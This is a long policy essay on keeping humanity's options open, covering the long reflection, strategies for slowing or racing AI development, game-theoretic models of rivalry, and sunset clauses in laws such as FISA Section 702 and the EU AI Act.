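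Ord rejects a single world state and would prefer the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a commenter similarly suggested allowing changes that are hard to reverse and banning only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson replied that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible at a high enough cost. If he is right, somebody has to decide what cost is too high, and this decision would determine how people may live.

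Another commenter gave the example of ageing. A government might fund research on Alzheimer's disease, but to keep the larger question open it would have to forbid treatments that let people live past 120, perhaps for millennia. It is hard to believe that citizens or their leaders would obey. The reflection would also begin only after humanity had dealt with its most urgent risks, including those from AI, so it can't help with decisions about AI in the next few years.

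### Delaying space settlement

A narrower proposal is to delay settling other star systems. If each system is much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to arrive could keep most of the universe's resources permanently. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. The decision about whether to delay could therefore come soon after very advanced AI arrives.

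Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that new space laws could include a clause making any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. The clause might meet little resistance today, because officials don't expect anyone to reach another star for decades. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a treaty written now could be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligence. That is a good reason to write a clause that only postpones decisions.

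Waiting to settle space seems to sacrifice little. Galaxies move out of reach each year as the universe expands, but Ord notes that the loss is a small share of the total. People also don't need to leave Earth soon for safety. Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, accepts a duty to settle space eventually to ensure human survival, but argues that settlements would not be an effective way to ensure it for the foreseeable future.

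Enforcing the delay is harder, since one group could defeat it with a single launch. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution that wanted to rule forever would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for space without permission. An authority that protected a long reflection and enforced a ban on space settlement would have to stop nearly the same things, so it would have the powers of a permanent ruler and differ mainly in its intentions.

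Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the world locked in once the range of likely long-term outcomes has become much smaller. An authority that could not be removed, but that faithfully carried out whatever people eventually decided, would lock in its own existence without locking in their values. If it could also decide who takes part in the long reflection, or when it ends, it would control the values as well. A ban on launches is safer in this respect than a full long reflection, because inspectors can enforce it without supervising what people believe or how they live.

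### Viatopia and renewable pauses

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general aim. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a stage at which society is heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A society that can't agree on which future it wants could still put itself in a better position to choose by aiming for material abundance, low risk of catastrophe, open debate and a wide range of possible futures.

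The provisional list of conditions also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This conflicts with keeping a wide range of futures possible, because some of those futures involve overturning them. A viatopia would have to rule out some options, such as dictatorship, to protect the rest. Most people would accept that, but they would disagree about what else to rule out.

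*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes starting very small. The country that leads in AI could pause frontier development for one month. By then, its leaders would know more and have better AI advice, and they could extend the pause if they needed longer. Similarly, a world convention with one month to write a constitution could adopt a temporary one for a year and then negotiate again. No one would have to commit to centuries of reflection at the beginning, though the process could last that long.

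This is lock-in escape velocity used for a better purpose. One commenter observed that a series of constitutions that each last longer than the one before is also a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. Another warned that people who favour fast progress will see a one-month pause as the first step towards an indefinite one, so explaining the plan openly may make even the first month harder to obtain. That suspicion would be reasonable, since the plan is meant to allow a short pause to lead to an indefinite one.

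A renewable pause differs from a self-extending regime in who can end it. If a pause lapses unless several independent governments renew it, any of them can end it by declining. If the officials who administer the pause can renew it themselves, their position is close to that of MacAskill's world government in its first ten years. The governments also have to stay independent, and MacAskill concedes that many plans for slowing AI, such as giving one country or project a secure lead, risk creating a single extremely powerful body.

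### Does survival keep every later choice open?

Extinction is the most obvious form of lock-in. Bostrom argued in 2013 that survival has great option value, since people who are unsure what a good future would be can leave the question to wiser descendants. The argument is meant to persuade even those who fear that the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Extinction can't be undone, while a surviving humanity could later decide to stop expanding or even to end itself.

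*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that the people in a terrible future would be unlikely to use this option. If they were wise, kind and united enough to stop, their world would probably not have become so terrible. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the possible harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems with the wrong goals. Those agents would make worse decisions than people would today.

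Suppose that humanity's future has a 70 per cent chance of being good, worth 50, and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, worth −100. Without an option to stop, survival is worth 35 − 30 = 5. If people would stop every bad future before it did any harm, survival would be worth 35, so the option would add 30. If they would stop only one in 20, the option would add 1.5. An average chance of stopping across all futures is misleading, because people are most able to stop in the futures where they least need to.

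Lukas Gloor, whom the same article quotes, makes this objection but still thinks the option is worth something, because even careful and well-meaning descendants would have some harm left to prevent and might discover considerations that change what people today regard as harm. He concludes that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction quite a bit, but not overwhelmingly. One commenter on the article went further and doubted that even a reflective human future would be good, since many people approve of harsh punishment or would accept enormous suffering for other goals. The commenter thought that keeping options open works best when the same person will later choose among them.

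Human extinction may also close off fewer options than it seems to. MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If all life on Earth ended, there would still be roughly an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction could be worth, for example, 75 per cent less than it first appears. MacAskill suspects most readers will expect them to be worse, but that is a judgement about the quality of the future, not only about whether there is one.

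MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, therefore reject the principle, which they attribute to Bostrom, that people who care about the long term should work only on reducing existential risk. They argue that people can also influence which values and institutions become permanent. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of their argument, replied that most lock-ins with such large effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. If so, the disagreement is partly about how to define existential catastrophe. It still matters to a funder who has supported work on preventing pandemics and asteroid impacts but none on how power might become entrenched.

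How such a funder should divide the money depends on how good the future is likely to be. In the example where people stop one bad future in 20, survival is worth 6.5, so a 10-point cut in the risk of extinction is worth 0.65. Making people 10 points more likely to stop a bad future is worth about 3 if humanity survives. If only 10 per cent of futures were bad, the cut in extinction risk would be worth more, at about 3.6, than making people more likely to stop a bad future, at 1.

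## Which AI strategies keep the most options open?

Like a funder who wants to keep the future open, anyone choosing an overall strategy for AI has to decide which bad outcomes to guard against first. Some people want to halt development now, while others would build the means to slow it down and decide later whether to use them. Some want democracies to gain a lead and use it to work on safety. Others would deter dangerous projects by threatening sabotage, and still others would spread AI and defensive technology as widely as possible. Supporters of each strategy say, or could say, that it keeps options open.

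### Halting now

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international halt to the development of more capable AI. A halt keeps the choice of whether to build superintelligence open to everyone, including people not yet born, but it forgoes whatever good more advanced AI would have done in the meantime.

A halt achieves little unless people use the time to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even today's most brilliant researchers could solve the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make some people smarter and leave the problem to those people. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it involves changing biological brains, because scientists would have to find a method, apply it, and wait while a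 small number of enhanced people did the research. Simulating a human brain on a computer might be faster with AI's help. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this, and the AI would need a lot of computing power, which a strict halt might forbid.

A halt might also end before this work was finished. If the halt collapsed after five years and the enhanced researchers needed 15, people would face the original danger again, having done little safety research on real systems in the meantime. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position.

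Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a huge effort is possible by pointing to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The war shows what countries can do once they agree that they are in danger, but they may not agree about superintelligence, which nobody has yet seen.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This plan keeps more options open than an unconditional halt because Lifland specifies what would end the pause. But China could catch up by prolonging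 the talks, so the United States would also have to decide in advance how much of its lead to risk.

Another way to sacrifice less is to halt only some kinds of AI. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre proposed giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building narrower tools instead. Carlsmith thinks such tools could in principle provide many of the same benefits, but guesses that people would have to sacrifice more than Aguirre hopes.

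### Building the means to slow down

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", which means preparing to restrain AI in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement with a similar aim. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The number of signatories had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

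Someone who thinks AI development should go faster today can sign such a statement, since it commits nobody to slow down. OpenAI endorsed it on the grounds that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* for preparing early, because otherwise people will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

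In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but outlines a US law for slowing down. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.

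The wait is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development beyond human control, but it would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. This is only weak confirmation, because Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and also relies on its modelling.

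In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days if the wait lasts 14 days, but by only 2.1 if it lasts 60. If longer waits are no more efficient than that, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of at least 174 days, almost twice the longest in Amodei's range. A shorter wait may still be worth having because it creates the option of a longer one. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the agency could later extend it from 60 days to 180 without a new law.

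These measures don't help if the people who can slow or stop AI development never do so. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. Karpf adds that supervisors inside a bank have influence because the government can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic's voluntary evaluators lack that backing.

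Events since September partly support Karpf. Leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic has committed to wait only 14 days, which *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links to investor pressure. Lifland estimates that the company's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. Anthropic is also developing its systems twice as fast as a year ago, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026).

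Amodei answers that only a law can bind every company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one passed, both the government and a model's developer would have the option to stop it.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavourable reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen report more sympathy among rival companies. OpenAI's leaders, for example, called on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could absorb the fixed costs while businesses that customise many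 small models could not. How far he is right depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, so it would exempt most small models, including any that somebody had made dangerous.

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. The danger is smaller within one country, because a regulator can approve or stop AI systems without owning any, much as the FAA certifies aircraft without building them. Rival countries have no neutral body to do this, so governments may merge their AI projects or let the strongest country police the rest. Making sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would also require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary".

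Carlsmith replies that AI could also concentrate power if it isn't restrained, and that a slowdown would give societies time to strengthen checks and balances. Governments could also divide control among several independent bodies. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. It probably depends on the tools used, since counting chips in data centres gives a government much less power over people than watching researchers does.

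### Gaining a lead first

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by growing quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In January 2026 he still opposed selling chips to China, according to Quartz.

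A coalition like the one Amodei proposed could use its lead to slow down and work on safety until its rivals had almost caught up. This was not the main purpose of his proposal, but the coalition could do it without anyone else's agreement. The option would belong to the coalition and last only as long as its lead. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown and that the US lead over China is far shorter. For instance, when the US government judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, American developers had a lead of at most about eight months to use.

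Trying to gain a lead can also speed up the race. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but believes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the good practices. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively, so setting an example is by itself a weak reason to be first.

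Fear of permanent dictatorship is a better reason for democracies not to slow down alone. An authoritarian government might overtake them and gain lasting military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit this. But Carlsmith is wary of restraint that depends on the military dominance of one coalition, even a democratic one. Its permanent superiority would close off many of the same choices for people outside it that a dictatorship would.

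### What if the rival would have held back?

The case for gaining a lead is strongest if the rival will race anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, but both would be better off if neither raced.

Carlsmith's two-country example works differently. The risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes first, 60 per cent if the rival does and 10 per cent if neither does. Suppose a surviving world is worth 100 to your country if it leads, 40 if the rival leads and 70 if they share power, while extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to be first if both rush. These values are invented, but they fit Carlsmith's description.

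| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Your country rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) ÷ 2 = 33 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt because each country does best by matching the other, like hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. A country should hold back only if it thinks the rival has more than about a 57 per cent chance of doing the same. If both governments put that chance at 50 per cent, both will rush and get 33 instead of 63, and each will conclude that it was right not to trust the other.

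Inspection tools would make it less risky to trust the rival. If your country could detect a rush early enough to join in while only slightly behind, holding back against a rushing rival might be worth 30 instead of 16. Your country should then hold back if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than about 19 per cent. People who are pessimistic about cooperation therefore also have a reason to build the means to slow down.

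Openly pursuing a decisive lead has the opposite effect, because the rival then expects a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. But until that offer came, China would have strong reasons to race or attack the American projects.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They might hack a training run or, in an extreme case, bomb a data centre. If the threat works, each major power keeps the option to stop another from deciding the future alone. Smaller countries keep that option only if a major power shares their interests. This strategy conflicts with forming a coalition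 to gain a decisive lead, because the coalition would be an obvious target for sabotage.

Carlsmith finds this kind of deterrence dangerously unstable because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects. A country that moved its computers underground might escape the threat, and a rival that anticipated the move would have a reason to attack early. Research on algorithms is also hard to sabotage because it needs few visible buildings. A mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

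The main advantage of deterrence, which Carlsmith recognises, is that it could grow out of existing rivalries without a treaty or new authority. Countries could also use it to support a treaty, by building their approved data centres where others could destroy them if the agreement broke down. Mild sabotage is fairly reversible, since a developer can usually restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. But for the same reason, a rival may have to keep repeating it or do something worse.

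### Spreading AI and defences widely

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worries that efforts to make AI safe could leave one company or government in control of it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as protection against pandemics and hacking, and developing them in ways that keep power dispersed.

Supporters of open-weight models also want to disperse control. Willison describes a joint letter from July 2026 in which technology companies defended such models. Anyone who has a model's weights keeps the option to use, study and change it, even if the developer or a government later objects. Customers did not have that option when they lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days.

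However, nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. This protects users' options, but it also makes a later slowdown harder to enforce. Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a separate reply, Amodei warned that attackers could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but added that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

A supporter of openness can answer that the value of being able to recall a model depends on who holds that power. This argument is strong for models that add little to what attackers can already do. It is weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a pandemic can't be reversed, whereas voters can replace a bad regulator. The argument becomes strong again if the regulator's power might become permanent.

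Defensive technology avoids most of this problem. Vaccines and secure software are useful whichever strategy governments later choose, and people can develop them without publishing the weights of a frontier model. In 2025 Buterin also suggested preparing a way to slow AI development in an emergency, using hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies regularly approved their use, so no single government would control the mechanism.

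### What each strategy keeps and gives up

| Strategy | Option kept | For whom | Until | Main price | What it closes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | Deciding later whether to build superintelligence | Everyone, including future generations | Enforcement fails | Delayed benefits | Learning from stronger models |
| Build the means to slow down | Slowing AI if the evidence of danger grows | Whoever controls the tools | AI outpaces the preparations | Cost of the tools and risk of abuse | Little until someone uses them |
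| Gain a lead | Slowing down without losing to a rival | The leading coalition | Rivals catch up | A faster race | Rivals' choices and perhaps cooperation |
| Threaten sabotage | Preventing another country's dominance | Major powers | Defences or secrecy improve | Risk of war | A secure lead for anyone |
| Spread AI and defences | Using and changing AI without permission | Anyone with suitable hardware | Indefinitely, for published weights | Misuse | Recall, and much of any later restraint |

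Building the means to slow down closes off the fewest options, and it also helps with some of the other strategies. Countries can't enforce a halt without inspections, and a coalition can't safely use up its lead without knowing how close its rivals are. But this strategy is good only if AI development is slow enough for the preparations to be finished. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year has more reason to prefer an immediate halt, even a badly enforced one.

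Many of the disagreements are about facts. Lifland and Amodei both want to avoid an AI catastrophe without letting China win. They differ over how long researchers need to make superintelligence safe, and Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on what the United States could achieve by slowing down alone. Carlsmith differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over whether today's researchers, with AI's help, can solve alignment. If AI systems made rapid progress on it, or clearly failed to, some of these people would probably change their minds.

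The dispute between supporters of openness and supporters of restraint is largely about whose options count and which irreversible outcome is worse. People who most fear extinction may accept inspectors as necessary, while people who most fear permanent tyranny may see the inspectors as the danger. The dispute is also partly factual, because the two sides disagree about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The choice between gaining a lead and deterring one also depends largely on whose options count, since a secure American lead would keep choices open for Americans and close them for China.

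In the two-country example, the best choice depends on both values and facts. If the rival will hold back, your country should too if rushing carries more than a 37 per cent chance of extinction. This threshold rises to 55 per cent if your country regards a world led by the rival as no better than extinction, and therefore values a shared world at 50 instead of 70. At Carlsmith's figure of 50 per cent, two advisers who agreed about the danger could still disagree about whether to rush, because they valued a rival-led world differently. Both would recommend rushing if the danger were 20 per cent and holding back if it were 80 per cent.

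## Do sunset clauses and staged rules keep policy flexible?

Advisers who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on a law that ends or changes as people learn more. Legislators can write such a law in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, but that it matters a great deal because passing any bill takes much effort. To keep a temporary law, its supporters have to win another vote, whereas they could keep a permanent one by blocking a repeal.

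A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it requires officials to evaluate a law by a certain date, but the law continues whatever they find. An adjustable threshold lets a regulator change a number in the law, such as the amount of computing power that triggers extra duties, without going back to the legislature. In a pilot scheme, a government tries a rule in one place or on one group for a limited time. For example, a city might allow delivery robots on the pavements in one district for a year and count the accidents.

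Legislators can also make a rule take effect only when a condition is met, such as a standards body publishing a test that companies can use. Ranchordas, a legal scholar who studies experimental legislation, discusses a simpler version, the sunrise clause, which delays a rule's start date.

| Tool | If nobody acts | Who has to act to prevent that |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law ends | Legislators who want to keep it |
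| Review clause | The law continues | Legislators who want to change it |
| Adjustable threshold | The number stays the same | The regulator |
| Pilot scheme | The ordinary rules return | Whoever wants to extend the trial |
| Conditional start | The rule never takes effect | Whoever can meet or certify the condition |

### Three American expiry dates

Americans have argued about expiry dates for laws since they wrote their constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton expected this limit to make Congress regularly debate the need for an army. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that each expiry would bring a period of lobbying and instability. Later cases give some support to both Hamilton and Madison.

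In 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on manufacturing certain semi-automatic weapons for civilians. The ban lapsed in September 2004, which Gersen's sources attribute to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics. The expiry date was a weak test of the policy because people could keep the weapons they already owned. Any effect on crime would have appeared slowly, and ten years may have been too short to see it.

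By contrast, most of the 2001 tax cuts outlasted their sunset clause. They were due to end after 2010, a date legislators chose mainly to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. Congress extended them for two years and in January 2013 made them permanent for most taxpayers. If it had done nothing, most voters' taxes would have gone up at once, so few politicians wanted to let the cuts expire.

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set about half of its surveillance powers to expire in 2005. Congress kept most of them in March 2006, after an intense debate and a three-month extension. A few still needed periodic renewal until they lapsed on 15 March 2020, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Senate approved a short extension the next day, but the House had already gone home, and the two chambers failed to agree on a longer bill that year.

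### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with those foreigners. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new date at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Congress made most of its changes to the law during renewals.

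When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, for example, it wrote into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches of Americans' data. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI's searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The new law can't explain the whole fall, because the FBI already had the procedures. The FBI also needed Congress to renew its powers, so the approaching expiry date may have encouraged it to search less.

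The next renewal failed, and on 12 June 2026 Section 702 lapsed for the first time. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes months of short extensions and a three-year renewal that passed the House in April but stalled in the Senate. On the day before the deadline, 19 Republicans and nearly all House Democrats voted against another short extension. Some of the Republicans wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. Democrats were also protesting President Trump's temporary choice of intelligence chief. Five days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated elections bill. Congress did debate the programme, as Hamilton would have hoped, but objections to the programme itself only partly explain the lapse.

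The surveillance continued after the lapse. In March, a court had approved it for another year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, says this will happen in March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target. Before the lapse, the House speaker had warned that about 65 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the programme. A month after it, Roll Call found that members were in no hurry to renew the programme.

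This transition rule prevented a sudden loss of intelligence but also removed much of the pressure to reach an agreement. By November, members of both parties hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats wanted to act before newly elected progressives arrived. More than 25 civil society groups objected to a renewal without a proper debate and vote. If the plan succeeds, Congress will have renewed the programme through a small part of a largely unrelated bill, even though the expiry date was meant to force Congress to examine it.

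### When do legislators really review a law?

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) summarises a study of Israel's parliament, where temporary laws rose from 3.5 per cent of all laws passed in the first parliament to 15.4 per cent in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislators nearly always renew them. But Bar-Siman-Tov found little sign that parliament was using them as experiments. A law can expire because the emergency it dealt with is over, without anyone checking whether it worked.

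Gersen finds that Congress does not renew expiring laws automatically. It gives some of them little attention and debates others as intensely as any permanent law. He thinks expiry dates are most useful when legislators are responding to a new and poorly understood risk. Kysar (2011), however, argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. Both may be right about Section 702, since Congress improved it at one renewal and lost control of it at the next.

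From 1976, about half of the US states passed laws that put expiry dates on government agencies or rules. The Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws* summarises a study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, which found that real output per person was on average about 27 per cent higher ten years after a state adopted such a law. Reviewing agencies seems unlikely to have so large an effect, and the estimate falls considerably when the study excludes states that lack a good comparison.

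The gains came mostly from the first few reviews, which got rid of the least useful agencies. The surviving agencies then learned how to pass, and the reviews became routine. Quandt concludes that sunset laws work when legislators have to vote for renewal, reviewers examine the agency closely, and people believe it could really close.

The American cases also suggest conditions that affect renewal, though there are too few cases to prove them. Renewal is nearly certain when a lapse would immediately cost many voters money. Congress is more likely to improve a law when some members want a specific change and have enough votes to delay renewal until they get it. An accidental lapse is more likely when several people can each block renewal and use that power to bargain over something else.

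Even a serious review can reach the wrong conclusion if the trial was misleading. Gersen explains that companies behave differently under a temporary rule than under a permanent one. If a rule requires expensive changes and companies expect it to end, they do as little as possible, so the rule looks ineffective and legislators drop it. If a temporary measure offers a benefit, such as a tax break, companies rush to use it before it expires, so it looks more effective than it is and legislators extend it.

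Gersen expects lawmakers to learn more under temporary laws when the evidence comes from a source other than the law's own effects, such as scientific research. By this reasoning, a three-year limit on training a certain kind of AI would be useful if researchers spent that time developing better safety tests. A three-year trial of a rule requiring companies to redesign their products would be less informative, because many companies would wait for it to expire.

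### The threshold and reviews in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes most of these tools. General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to pose a systemic risk, and their developers have extra safety duties. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a few months. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold.

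A fixed threshold would soon stop tracking capability. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability threefold a year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need about 10²⁴ two years later. To keep covering such models, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to about a ninth of its original level. But it could also raise the threshold if models of that size turned out to be harmless, or if developers persuaded it that they were.

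The Commission's power to make such changes is itself due to expire five years after the Act came into force, but it renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. They can therefore take the power back without having to vote regularly to keep it in force.

As adopted in 2024, the Act also required the Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. It requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

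### The digital omnibus

The European Parliament adopted the Act's first major revision, a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus, in June 2026, before the full evaluation. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the omnibus moved the main duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Others now start in August 2028, when the law is expected to take full effect, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system started on time.

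The Commission had originally proposed that the high-risk duties apply once it had confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case this took too long. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. These are easier for companies to plan around, and nobody can put off the duties by working slowly on the standards. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to either comply without them or ask for another delay.

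Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the omnibus only bought time. This is a little unfair to the whole package, which also simplified duties for smaller organisations and extended the bans to uses such as sexual deepfakes made without consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). But the objection is fair for the main high-risk duties, since the requirements for risk management, data and human oversight remain unchanged, according to Mills. A 16-month delay has quasi-option value only if legislators are willing to change those requirements in response to what they learn.

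The delay also gave companies more reason to gamble on another one before the December 2027 deadline. Parliament voted less than two months before the duties were due to start, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money more than a year early, while those that had gambled on a delay had avoided doing so.

### State laws and the federal override

American states have also changed AI laws before applying them. In 2025 Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI from February to June 2026. That December, New York's governor signed a safety law for frontier developers, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's lighter one. Neither state needed a sunset clause to do this. A law is probably easiest to change before companies have spent money complying with it, but at that stage nobody has learned anything from applying it.

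The larger dispute is over whether states should be able to make such laws at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were already trying again in November. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) shows that the dispute continued in 2026 and that the privacy group EPIC had opposed each federal attempt.

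In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for only three years. In return, it would require audits of leading developers twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the draft and quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by September.

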